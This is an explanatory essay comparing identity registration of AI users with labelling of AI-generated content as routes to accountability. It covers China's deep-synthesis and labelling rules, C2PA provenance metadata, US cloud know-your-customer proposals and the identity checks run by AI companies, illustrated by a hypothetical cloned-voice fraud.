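# Registering AI users by identity or labelling AI content in public: two routes to accountability

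## What registration and labels each reveal, and to whom

Governments have two main ways to make someone answer for harm done by AI-generated content. Registration requires users to prove who they are to the provider, the organisation that offers the AI system, before they can use all or part of the service. Labelling requires the content to carry a mark of its origin. An explicit label is one people can see or hear, such as a caption or a spoken notice. An implicit label is stored in the file, or in the sound or picture itself, where software can read it and people normally don't notice it. China requires both registration and labels. The European Union and California have built their rules around labels, and some AI companies now ask certain users for identity documents.

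Registration and labelling give different information to different people, so registration is not simply a stricter version of labelling.

### The finance chief's voice

Someone downloads a recording of a company's earnings call, extracts half a minute of the finance chief speaking, and uploads it to a voice-cloning service. The service returns a forty-second clip of a clone of the finance chief's voice saying that the company cannot repay a loan due on Friday. The user posts the clip on a social platform from a new account. By the afternoon, strangers have reposted it thousands of times, the share price has dropped, and lenders are calling the finance chief.

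Anyone who has to deal with this clip may need to find out three things:

- Is the clip synthetic?
- Which service made it?
- Who asked for it?

A lender deciding whether to react to the clip needs to know only whether it is synthetic. The police want to know who made it. Proof that the clip is fake doesn't help them identify that person, and neither does a list of everyone with an account at the cloning service, because the list doesn't show which customer made the clip.

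Anyone can learn from a label whether a clip is synthetic, and sometimes which service made it. Registration lets the provider identify who requested the clip, and the state can also learn that person's name if the law lets officials ask for it.

Besides the user and the provider, the case involves a platform (the service on which the clip spreads), viewers (here mostly listeners), an authority such as the police, a regulator or a court, and the depicted person, whose voice or face appears in the content. EU law also defines a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to the EU's rules, providers put machine-readable marks in the output and deployers label the deepfakes they publish. If the company had cloned its own finance chief for a video to investors,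 it would be the deployer and would have to label the video. The fraudster in the invented case is unlikely to label the clip, so a mark that the provider adds automatically matters more.

### How a mark gets into the clip

The simplest implicit label is metadata, which is information stored in a file along with the content, like the date and camera model in a digital photograph. Provenance data is metadata, or a similar record, about how, when and with which system someone made the content. The best-known open standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials.

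In outline, a voice-cloning service labels a clip under the C2PA standard by writing a few statements into the file: the time, the tool, and the fact that an AI system generated the sound. Its software then computes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the clip, and signs the whole record with a secret key. A listener with compatible software can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed the clip or the record since. As C2PA also notes, this does not confirm that what the voice says is true.

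Metadata is also easy to remove, as C2PA concedes. A watermark is harder to remove because the provider embeds it in the sound or image. In an audio clip, the provider makes small changes to the sound wave that a detector can pick up but a listener can't hear. If someone strips the metadata from the clip, software can use the watermark to find a copy of the metadata in online storage.

To fingerprint a clip, the provider computes and keeps a compact description of it, then later compares that description with any suspicious clip. This adds nothing to the clip itself. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that signatories to the EU code in most cases use at least two of these methods, normally signed metadata plus an imperceptible watermark, while fingerprints or logs of outputs are optional. Free-form text cannot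 carry metadata, and the code exempts passages under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from watermarking.

How much a listener learns depends on what the provider puts in the mark. Under California's SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026), the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, but it need not include the user's name. A listener who runs the finance chief's clip through a checking tool would learn that it is synthetic and which service made it.

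Whether a label names the content's creator is a design choice. C2PA's core standard does not cover creators' identities, but extensions to it let creators add that information. The World Privacy Forum, a research group that has studied the standard, points out that products built on it can record details about the creator and the precise place where they made a file. If labels are to name nobody, a law or a company therefore has to specify that.

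A valid mark gives a listener good evidence that a particular system made the clip, but a missing mark is weak evidence of anything. The clip could be a genuine recording, come from a tool that adds no marks, or have lost its mark since it was made. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe."

### How a provider learns who the user is

The simplest common identity check uses a phone number. The service sends a code to the number and the user types it in, which shows only that the user controls the number. If anyone has the user's name, it is the phone company, so the check is only as reliable as the phone company's own check on whoever bought the SIM card. Real-name rules, which require all users of a kind of service to register, often rely on this method because nearly everyone has a phone.

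A document check is more demanding. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the company's check for some Claude users. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can open the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal, and will disclose them in response to valid legal process. OpenAI runs a similar check on some customers, and it can fail if the selfie does not match the portrait on the document.

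Even a perfect check of this kind only ties a person to an account, whereas the police start with a clip. Traceability, the ability to get from a piece of content to the person who had it made, requires several steps. Someone must work out which service made the clip. The provider must then find the clip in its logs, and the logs must show which account requested it. The identity record helps only after these steps, and even then it names the account holder, who may have lent or lost the account.

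The implicit label often makes the start of this chain possible. It gives the police the provider's name and perhaps a unique identifier. Without it, they may have to ask one provider after another to search its records. The identifier means nothing to the public, but a provider that recorded which account received it can quickly look up the user. Nobody can tell from the clip whether the provider keeps such records.

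The parties to the case end up with quite different views of it:

| Party | Is the clip synthetic? | Which service made it? | Who asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Yes, from an explicit label or a checking tool, if a mark survives | Sometimes, if the mark includes the provider's name | No |
| Platform | Yes, if its software reads marks on uploads | Sometimes, from the same mark | No; it knows only which account posted the clip |
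| Provider | Yes, if it recognises its own mark or output | Only whether its own service did | Yes, if it registered the user and kept logs |
| Depicted person | Already knows | Sometimes, from a checking tool | No, unless an authority or court passes on the name |
| Authority | Yes, from a checking tool or an expert | Sometimes, from the mark or from enquiries | Only with records from the provider or platform |

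The finance chief is the one person who needs no label to know the clip is fake, but depends on other people seeing one.

All of this assumes that the user reaches the model through a provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. If the fraudster cloned the voice that way, no service opened an account, checked a passport or logged the request. A developer can ship code that adds a watermark, but the person running the model controls that code and may be able to switch it off.

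### Who has to answer, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave accountability a narrower meaning than it has in most policy debates. An actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where the names of the officials in question are usually known. AI content can be anonymous, so holding someone accountable for it first requires identifying the person responsible.

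Registration identifies users, which makes it possible to demand an explanation from them or impose consequences. But a name in a provider's database doesn't oblige anyone to explain anything until the police, a regulator or a court requests the name and acts on it. The only consequence the provider can impose by itself is closing the account. It doesn't need a legal name to do that, though having one makes it harder for the same person to come back.

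For the user, a public label serves none of the three. Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. But a label that names the service makes the provider identifiable. The finance chief's lawyers could write to the cloning company and ask why its system copied a stranger's voice from an uploaded recording. Unlike the fraudster, the company can be found and has a business to lose. This is a real form of accountability, though it applies to the provider rather than the person who typed the request.

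Registration and labels also act at different times. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, although the prospect of it can deter people beforehand. A label can help while the listener is deciding what to believe. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), which covers guidance issued that July, gives the purpose of the EU's labelling duties as helping people recognise AI content, which should reduce deception and manipulation. If lenders had seen a label on the clip and believed it, most of the damage might have been avoided, even with the fraudster still unknown. Registration might lead to a conviction a year later, but the share price would already have fallen.

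### Age checks and consent are different demands

An age check and an identity check establish different facts, though users may confuse them because both can involve holding a passport up to a phone. *Age assurance* is the umbrella term for ways of establishing how old someone is, and *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a research review, distinguishes several of them. Age verification relies on authoritative evidence such as an official document. Age estimation infers an age from signals such as the shape of a face, and need not establish who the person is. With self-declaration, the service accepts the age the user gives.

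Anthropic's age check and identity check both begin with a selfie but reveal very different amounts about the user. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes the age check, in which an outside firm, Yoti, can estimate the user's age from the selfie without a document. Yoti deletes the images after checking the age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. In the identity check, Persona holds the document and the selfie in a form that Anthropic can consult. If the voice-cloning service had run only the age check, the police could have learned from it only that the account holder had passed as an adult.

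Official age checks can work the same way. The EU has developed an app that people set up with a passport or national identity card. DW reports that they can then use it to confirm they are above a certain age without revealing who they are. In April, the European Commission asked member countries to make the app available by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). Although people need an identity document to set up the app, an age rule of this kind is not a registration rule, because the difference depends on which facts reach the provider and which of them anyone keeps.

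Registration establishes who the user is, but not whether the depicted person consented. A fraudster could pass the strictest document check without having permission to use the finance chief's voice, while an employee with an unverified account might have the finance chief's written agreement. China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, AGORA copy) treat identity and consent separately. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities. Article 14 requires providers whose tools edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. It does not require the provider to register the depicted person, who may never have heard of the service.

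### Four positions

There are four main positions on what the law should require. China's is that providers should verify every user and label what their services produce. A second, narrower position is that providers should check identity only where the access they give could do serious harm. It is modelled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties, under which a business verifies its customers and looks harder at the riskier ones. A third would forbid anyone, registered or not, to generate a real person's face or voice without that person's consent. The EU and California rules come closest to the fourth, that the public should be able to recognise AI-generated content from its marks without learning who made it.

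## China's position: verify every user and label the output

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, treats registration and labels as parts of one system. In March 2025 it issued labelling rules with the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. A CAC official told reporters that the rules focused on which content AI had generated, who had generated it and where it came from. *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a bilingual edition of the rules from the newsletter Geopolitechs, includes the interview.

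The lenders, lawyers and police dealing with the finance chief's clip had roughly the same questions. China requires the provider to collect the answers in advance. The provider must know who its users are, screen what they make, mark the output, and keep records that link the mark to the user.

### The regulators' case

The case for the rules is that anyone can now make a convincing fake in minutes, and millions of people may see it before anyone checks it. Geopolitechs recounts examples from the months before the rules. Over the National Day holiday of 2024, videos that cloned the voice of Lei Jun, chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. In January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated after an earthquake in Tibet.

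In a third episode, the police found the author. On 10 March 2025, a user surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to write a story about an unnamed star who had lost a fortune gambling abroad. Xu posted it on several platforms, and web users decided that the star was the singer Jay Chou, whose management company denied it. On 14 March, the Ministry of Public Security announced its findings, and Xu served eight days of administrative detention. The police could have identified Xu through either the AI app or the accounts that spread the story, because Chinese law requires users to give their real identity for both.

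Xu wanted readers to believe the story and had no reason to leave a label on it. This is probably the best argument for combining the two measures. Labels help the public recognise AI content from people who follow the rules or don't think about them, and registration gives the police a way to find people who remove the labels. The CAC's announcement, reprinted at zgm.cn, also describes labels as a technical means of supervision and tracing, as well as of alerting people.

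Another reason regulators put most of the work on providers is that a registered company runs each generation service, and the state can suspend the service. Jin Bo, a deputy director at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, describes labelling laws around the world as a move from reviewing content after publication to building in controls when a system generates it. On this view, checking content at the source takes less work than tracking down copies later, and it also covers content that its author never posts under their own name.

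Cost also shaped the rules. The CAC says it chose not to require watermarks in sound, images and video, or hidden marks in text, because they remain technically difficult or could burden companies. It settled on written notices, audio cues and file metadata, which are cheap.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, which contain the identity check, have aims well beyond preventing fraud and impersonation. Their stated purposes include carrying forward the "Core Socialist Values" and protecting national security, and they require services to keep to "the correct political direction". They prohibit content that harms the nation's image as well as content that harms other people's rights. The identity records can therefore be used against political offences as well as fraud such as a fake earnings call, and the rules do not separate the two uses.

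### Where the duty to verify comes from

The Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The definition includes question-and-answer dialogue and text-to-speech, so it covers chatbots as well as voice cloning.

Under Article 9, providers must verify each user's identity using a mobile phone number, an identity card number, the credit code that the state assigns to registered organisations, or the national online identity service. They must not offer publishing services to anyone they have not verified.

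The duty covers users of the service in general, while the ban covers only publishing. The provider of a tool that returns a voice clip as a file, with no page on which to post it, might argue that the ban doesn't apply to an unverified person trying it out. But the general duty leaves little room for that argument. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the law firm DLA Piper's guide to the country's AI rules, interprets Article 9 as requiring the check before a provider releases the service to the user.

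If the user gives only a phone number, the phone company should hold the name. The Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who provides phone or network access, domain registration, publishing services or instant messaging to obtain real identity information, and to refuse customers who withhold it. myctrl.tools' *Article 24* has the English text, numbered as it was before the January 2026 amendment. Police who get a phone number from an AI provider should therefore be able to learn the user's legal identity with one request to the phone company. If a business customer registered with its credit code, the registration identifies only the company, which then has to work out which employee made the clip.

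China's main rules for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), contain no real-name duty of their own, though summaries differ on this point. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made providers require real identity information from users in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, shows that this sentence was dropped. The final Article 9 requires providers to sign a service agreement with users who register, setting out each side's rights and duties.

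Despite the deletion, Chinese law still requires real names for generative AI services, through rules other than the 2023 measures. The draft had cited the Cybersecurity Law as the basis of the duty, and that law still applied. So did the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which had come into force six months earlier. The Cybersecurity Law alone might not cover a chatbot that answers one person in private, because such a chatbot is not obviously a publishing service or an instant messenger. For a service like that, the real-name rule rests mainly on Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

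The final measures also bar providers from collecting personal information they do not need and from unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that could identify a user. Because the second ban covers only unlawful retention, a provider may still keep these records when another rule requires it.

### What the provider screens and keeps

Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, using software or human reviewers. They must also keep network logs and a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, save the records and report it to the authorities. They can warn the user, restrict functions, suspend the service or close the account.

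For the finance chief's clip, this would mean checking the uploaded half-minute of speech, the script about the loan and the finished recording. A filter might stop the clip from leaving the service, which neither a label nor an identity record can do. But a sentence about a company missing a loan payment is ordinary business news, so the software would have to recognise the voice, or a reviewer would have to suspect the purpose. The consent prompt in Article 14 would help only if the user were honest.

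If the clip got through, Article 11 would require the provider, once it discovered the falsehood, to rebut the rumour, save the records and report the matter. Article 21 obliges providers to cooperate with inspections by the internet, telecommunications and public security authorities, and to supply data and technical help. Officials who find a serious security risk can also tell a provider to stop registering new users. An American or European provider may face some of these demands through a court or a specific law, whereas any provider running a service in China has a standing duty to watch, record and report.

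### Visible labels, file labels and the platform's check

The Deep Synthesis Provisions require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires providers to attach marks that do not interfere with use, and to store logs. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the output could confuse or mislead the public. The services it lists include voice imitation, face swapping, realistic virtual scenes and text that simulates a human writer. For other services, providers need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels.

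These articles did not specify the design of the labels. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, and a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, now specify it. Files that users download or export must also carry the explicit label, so a notice on the provider's website is not enough.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires label text on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side. The same minimum applies to video, where the label must appear in the opening frames and stay for at least two seconds. An audio clip needs either a spoken notice at normal speed or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Either may come at the start, middle or end of the clip.

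For the forty-second clip, a provider could comply by putting four tones after the last word. A lender who had never heard of the convention would not know what they meant, and the fraudster could cut them off in any audio editor. The standard also permits a spoken notice, which would be much clearer, but leaves the choice to the provider.

The measures do not rely only on the provider's label. A platform that receives an upload must check it and tell viewers how sure it is. It writes the result into the file as a number:

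| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
| No metadata and no declaration, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |

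A user's own admission counts for less than metadata, which is a little odd because few people would falsely say they had used AI. Presumably the drafters reserved the firmest wording for something the platform can check in the file. The third row is the hardest for platforms because it depends on software that guesses from the content and can miss AI content or flag human work. If the platform finds none of the three signals, it adds no notice, and viewers can't tell whether the clip is AI-generated.

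Users who post AI-generated content must also declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The measures extend the 2022 ban on removing labels so that it also covers forging them and supplying tools or services for removing them, but they limit the ban to malicious acts. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it generates content with AI and check its labelling documents.

### The cloned clip, field by field

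The implicit label is a short string of text in the file's metadata. If the voice-cloning service were Chinese, it would write something like this into the clip (the company code and content number are invented):

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"001191330000EXAMPLE00110001",
"ProduceID":"VC7F3K9",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"001191330000EXAMPLE00110001",
"PropagateID":"VC7F3K9",
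"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

*Label* holds the number from the platform's test. The provider knows that its own system made the clip, so it writes 1.

*ContentProducer* is the service's name or code. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a guide for the company's customers, explains how to build the code. The first two digits give the version of the coding rules. The third is 1 for an organisation or 2 for an individual. The fourth shows that an organisation's credit code follows, which takes up the next eighteen characters. The code then has a 1 for a generation service and a four-character number for the particular service or model. When the third digit is 2, the individual is someone offering the service, not someone using it.

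*ProduceID* is the provider's unique number for this clip. *ContentPropagator* and *PropagateID* identify the platform that spreads the clip and give that platform's number for it. Since no platform has handled the clip yet, the standard requires the provider to repeat its own details in these two fields. The two reserved fields can hold a digital signature or similar protection against tampering, but the standard does not require one. Without it, a forger could enter another company's code in the string, and no one could detect the forgery from the file alone.

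When the user posts the clip, the platform reads the 1, puts a notice beside the post and writes in its own details:

```
"ContentPropagator":"001191110000SAMPLE000220001",
"PropagateID":"P5520418"
```

The standard allows only one such label per file. If someone downloads the clip and posts it on a second platform, that platform's details seem to replace the first platform's. The label therefore identifies the service that made the clip and the latest platform to handle it, but not the platforms in between.

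None of the fields in China's file label contains a user's name, phone number or account, so the label reveals no more about the user to the public than California's does. It identifies a company as the answer to the official's question of "who generated it". However, the standard requires only that *ProduceID* be a unique number, so a provider could build an account number into it.

The police can go further by looking up the credit code to find the cloning company and asking it about VC7F3K9. The company searches its logs for the request and finds the account that made it. Because of Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, that account is linked to a phone number or identity card number. If it is a phone number, the phone company can supply the name. The police can also trace P5520418 to the account that posted the clip. The platform offers a publishing service, so the Cybersecurity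 Law requires it to know who that user is as well. If the two accounts belong to different people, the police can question both.

The logs are the least specified part of this process. Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to store log information in accordance with the law, but does not require every content number to lead to an account. A provider could therefore write a correct string into each file while keeping poor records. The string also has to remain in the file, and the rules only encourage a watermark as a backup. If both the string and the watermark are missing, the police can still start from the account that posted the clip.

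### Clean output for a logged user

Article 9 of the Labelling Measures (a different Article 9 from the one on identity checks) lets a provider supply output without the explicit label at a user's request. The service agreement must spell out the user's duty to label the content and responsibility for its use, and the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The two English translations differ on what those logs contain. The AGORA database reprints a version of the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) that refers only to "relevant logs". Geopolitechs prints the Chinese text beside its translation, and the Chinese specifies logs that include information on the recipient. Under the Chinese text, the provider must record who received the unlabelled file. Article 16 of the earlier rules leaves this link from content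 to person vague.

The exception is useful to, for example, a studio making an advertisement with a synthetic narrator, which would not want a spoken warning in the middle of the recording. The CAC says it wrote the exception in response to demand from society and industry. It also says the public still gets the label, because the user must declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by the research group Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), points out that the implicit label stays in the file throughout.

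Still, the Article 9 exception replaces a label that everyone could hear with records that only the provider and the state can consult. These records, an agreement in which the user accepted responsibility and a log of who received the file, strengthen the authority's position. Listeners, whom the ordinary label warns even if the user is dishonest, get a warning under the exception only if the user keeps the promise to label the file or a platform detects it.

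The fraudster could ask for an unlabelled copy of the finance chief's clip. Article 9 does not require users to give a reason, so the fraudster would only have to accept the terms to download it. Breaking those terms would add to the case against them, and the log would help the police prove it, but the lenders would hear a recording with no label. If the platform read the metadata, it would add a notice beside the post, which would restore the public label. If the fraudster had lost the metadata by re-exporting the file, there might be no notice, and the police would also lose the pointer to the provider that held the log.

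So the log is a reasonable substitute for the label in punishing the fraudster, provided that the police can find the right company, but it is a poor way to warn lenders on the afternoon the clip spreads. A provider could also lawfully delete the record after the six-month minimum, and a patient fraudster could wait to release the clip until the record was gone. Other records, such as the account's registration, might survive, but they would not show that the account had requested this clip.

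Providers have found a commercial use for the exception. OCPL compares two services from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Dramart, which makes short videos, points users to an option without the visible mark and explains the legal requirements for using it. Dreamina, an image and video generator, puts visible marks on free users' output and sells unmarked output to subscribers. The measures do not set a price for unmarked output or forbid charging for it. But when paying removes the visible label, the label starts to look like a feature of the free tier, and people may reasonably conclude that unmarked content comes from a better product.

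### Penalties and changes in 2026

The rules contain few penalties of their own. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Labelling Measures both refer violations to other laws, under which the police can detain a user or prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The draft generative AI measures of 2023 would have fined providers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases. The final text dropped the fine and kept warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service. DLA Piper notes that the authorities can also block or blacklist a business, which is likely to harm a large app far more than a fine of that size.

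The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security do most of the enforcing. According to OCPL, the CAC concentrates on providers, platforms and app stores, while the ministry pursues users who create fake news. The CAC can check compliance through labels and filings, but the ministry needs to identify the user. It remains unclear how the two refer cases to each other, so tracing a missing label to a registered user may be harder in practice than the metadata string makes it appear.

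Enforcement grew in 2026, and labelling was among the main reasons, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps that the CAC sanctioned for labelling violations. Jimeng AI is the Chinese name of Dreamina, which sells unmarked output to subscribers. The sanction does not mean that the subscription itself was the offence, but it shows that the Article 9 exception has not protected a large provider from action over labels.

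The largest figures come from the CAC's campaign against misuse of AI. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, states that by 2 September 2026 the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and pressed chatbot companies to comply with the labelling rules. The combined totals show that the state can act on a large scale, but they give little indication of how often a label or an identity record led to an offender, because a platform can close an account without finding out who owns it.

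In July, China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported a court ruling that held users liable for content they generate. Such a ruling makes registration more useful to the state and to victims, because someone has to identify the user before a court can hold them liable.

The legal framework is still changing. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a general clause on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Rules for AI services that simulate human personality took effect on 15 July. They prohibit virtual companions for minors, which gives providers a reason to learn users' ages as well as their identities. In April the CAC published a draft on digital humans that would require clear labels wherever virtual avatars appear. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan, issued in May, calls for faster work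 on comprehensive AI legislation but sets no date for a law.

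## The case for checking identity only where the risk is high

Under China's rules, a student who wants help with an essay has to register, just like someone who clones a finance chief's voice. Supporters of a narrower rule think registering the student is mostly wasted effort. They would have providers check identity only when someone wants a capability that could do serious harm, buys a very large amount of computing power, or behaves in a way that suggests abuse.

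The idea comes from banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duties, but most of the AI proposals drop the requirement to verify every customer and keep only the closer checks on risky ones.

The argument for checking identity only where the risk is high is that the burden of checks (effort, lost customers, stored passports) grows with the number of people they cover, while most of the danger comes from a few of those people. A provider that checks a few thousand customers can examine passports, find out who owns each company and ask what the work is for, but one that has to check a hundred million will probably settle for a phone number, which Chinese law allows. People with good reasons to withhold their names, such as someone asking a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner, could also keep using AI anonymously.

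Checking identity only where the risk is high depends on the provider recognising a risky customer before it knows who the customer is. It has to judge by what the customer asks for, how much they buy and how they behave. The most detailed proposals use the amount of computing power bought, which is the easiest of these to measure.

### Cloud customers and large training runs

The first American rules in this area were about hackers rather than AI. In *Executive Order 13984*, issued on 19 January 2021, Trump (2021) told the Commerce Department to draft rules for companies that rent out servers, a business called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Foreign hackers were renting American servers, and they had often moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence before officials could identify them through legal process.

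The order's remedy was for providers to collect the records in advance. They would verify the identity of every foreign person who opened an account, even for a free trial, and keep the person's name, address, national identification number, payment details, email address and phone number. They would also record the IP addresses used to reach the account and the time of each visit. The department could exempt providers that followed good security practice, and could restrict accounts from countries or people that hackers relied on heavily.

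Foreign status is a weak trigger for identity checks because it doesn't depend on what the customer does. A bakery in Lisbon renting a small server for its website would have to identify itself, while an American company renting thousands of AI chips would not. A provider also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information. The order makes this easier by counting anyone located in the United States as a US person, so an internet address gives at least a first guess.

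Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a trigger that follows capability more closely. Training the most capable models takes an enormous amount of computation, which most developers rent from a few large cloud companies. The government would set a threshold in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert those records into FLOP without looking at a customer's code or data. They might set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, check a customer's identity before the customer reached it, and cut off anyone who reached it without being checked.

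The check would be demanding. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a list of directors and an explanation of how it would use the computing power. Everyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it would give their full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The cloud provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, for example because they were on a US sanctions list, had unclear funding, or wanted far more computing power than the most advanced models normally need.

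Very few customers would have their identity checked. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold at the time. They also expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either very little computing power or a great deal.

People can avoid a threshold by splitting up their activity to stay under it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making several smaller ones, a practice called structuring. An AI developer might similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim propose that the companies compare customers using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common, though competition law might restrict this. Enforcement would also matter.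 American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that the scheme has gaps. Some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but a threshold low enough to catch them would produce more reports than anyone could handle. The scheme also covers training a model but not using one. The fraudster who cloned the finance chief's voice would fall far below the threshold, because cloning a voice takes very little computation.

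President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI took up part of the idea. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. The department's draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed in January. It combined the 2021 order with part of the 2023 one, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). The rule would have required cloud companies to run identification programmes for all foreign customers and report the large training runs.

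Industry objected mainly to the identification programmes. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expected the rule to harm companies, users' privacy and ultimately national security. The think tank ITIF agreed with the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would be ineffective and would put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. The Institute for Security and Technology worked on an exemption in the draft rule, under which a provider with a good programme for deterring abuse might be able to monitor what its customers do instead of identifying them.

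The draft had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy used for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on large training runs. The identification programmes rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. Senators led by Mitt Romney introduced S.5616 in December 2024. The bill would have required customer checks for large-scale computing by statute, as part of a wider system for overseeing the most advanced models. It lapsed a few weeks later, when that Congress ended.

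### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

While the government's proposals stalled, the companies introduced their own checks. OpenAI started with developers. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news report, organisations had to verify their identity from April 2025 to build software on OpenAI's more advanced models. A representative must upload a physical government identity document, and OpenAI doesn't accept digital licences. Each document can verify only one organisation in 90 days, which makes it harder for one person to run many accounts. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent unsafe use while keeping advanced AI available to developers in general.

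This approach is close to a purely risk-based one, since only access to advanced capabilities triggers the check. However, "advanced" is a rough proxy for "dangerous", so a company that wants the better model to summarise its invoices also has to verify its identity.

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor. It considers how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, how they use the service and what age they gave. If the system concludes that the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT restricts some content without asking for proof of age. If the system misjudges an adult, they can lift the restrictions with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the region. Most adults therefore never show a document, and those who do are presumably the ones whose use resembles a teenager's. However, OpenAI has to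 analyse everyone's habits to make these predictions.

Both companies also reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets verified security professionals use its models more freely for work that safeguards would otherwise restrict. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a more limited group, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Users get greater access in return for these checks, which probably makes the checks easier to accept.

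Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, the checks applied to a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive. These users need to have the physical document with them and may have to take a live selfie. Software turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the portrait on the document. Anthropic expects the process to take less than five minutes. Users who fail can try again and then ask the company to review the case. Users who pass can still be banned for other reasons, which Anthropic said in June include breaching its usage policy, being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location.

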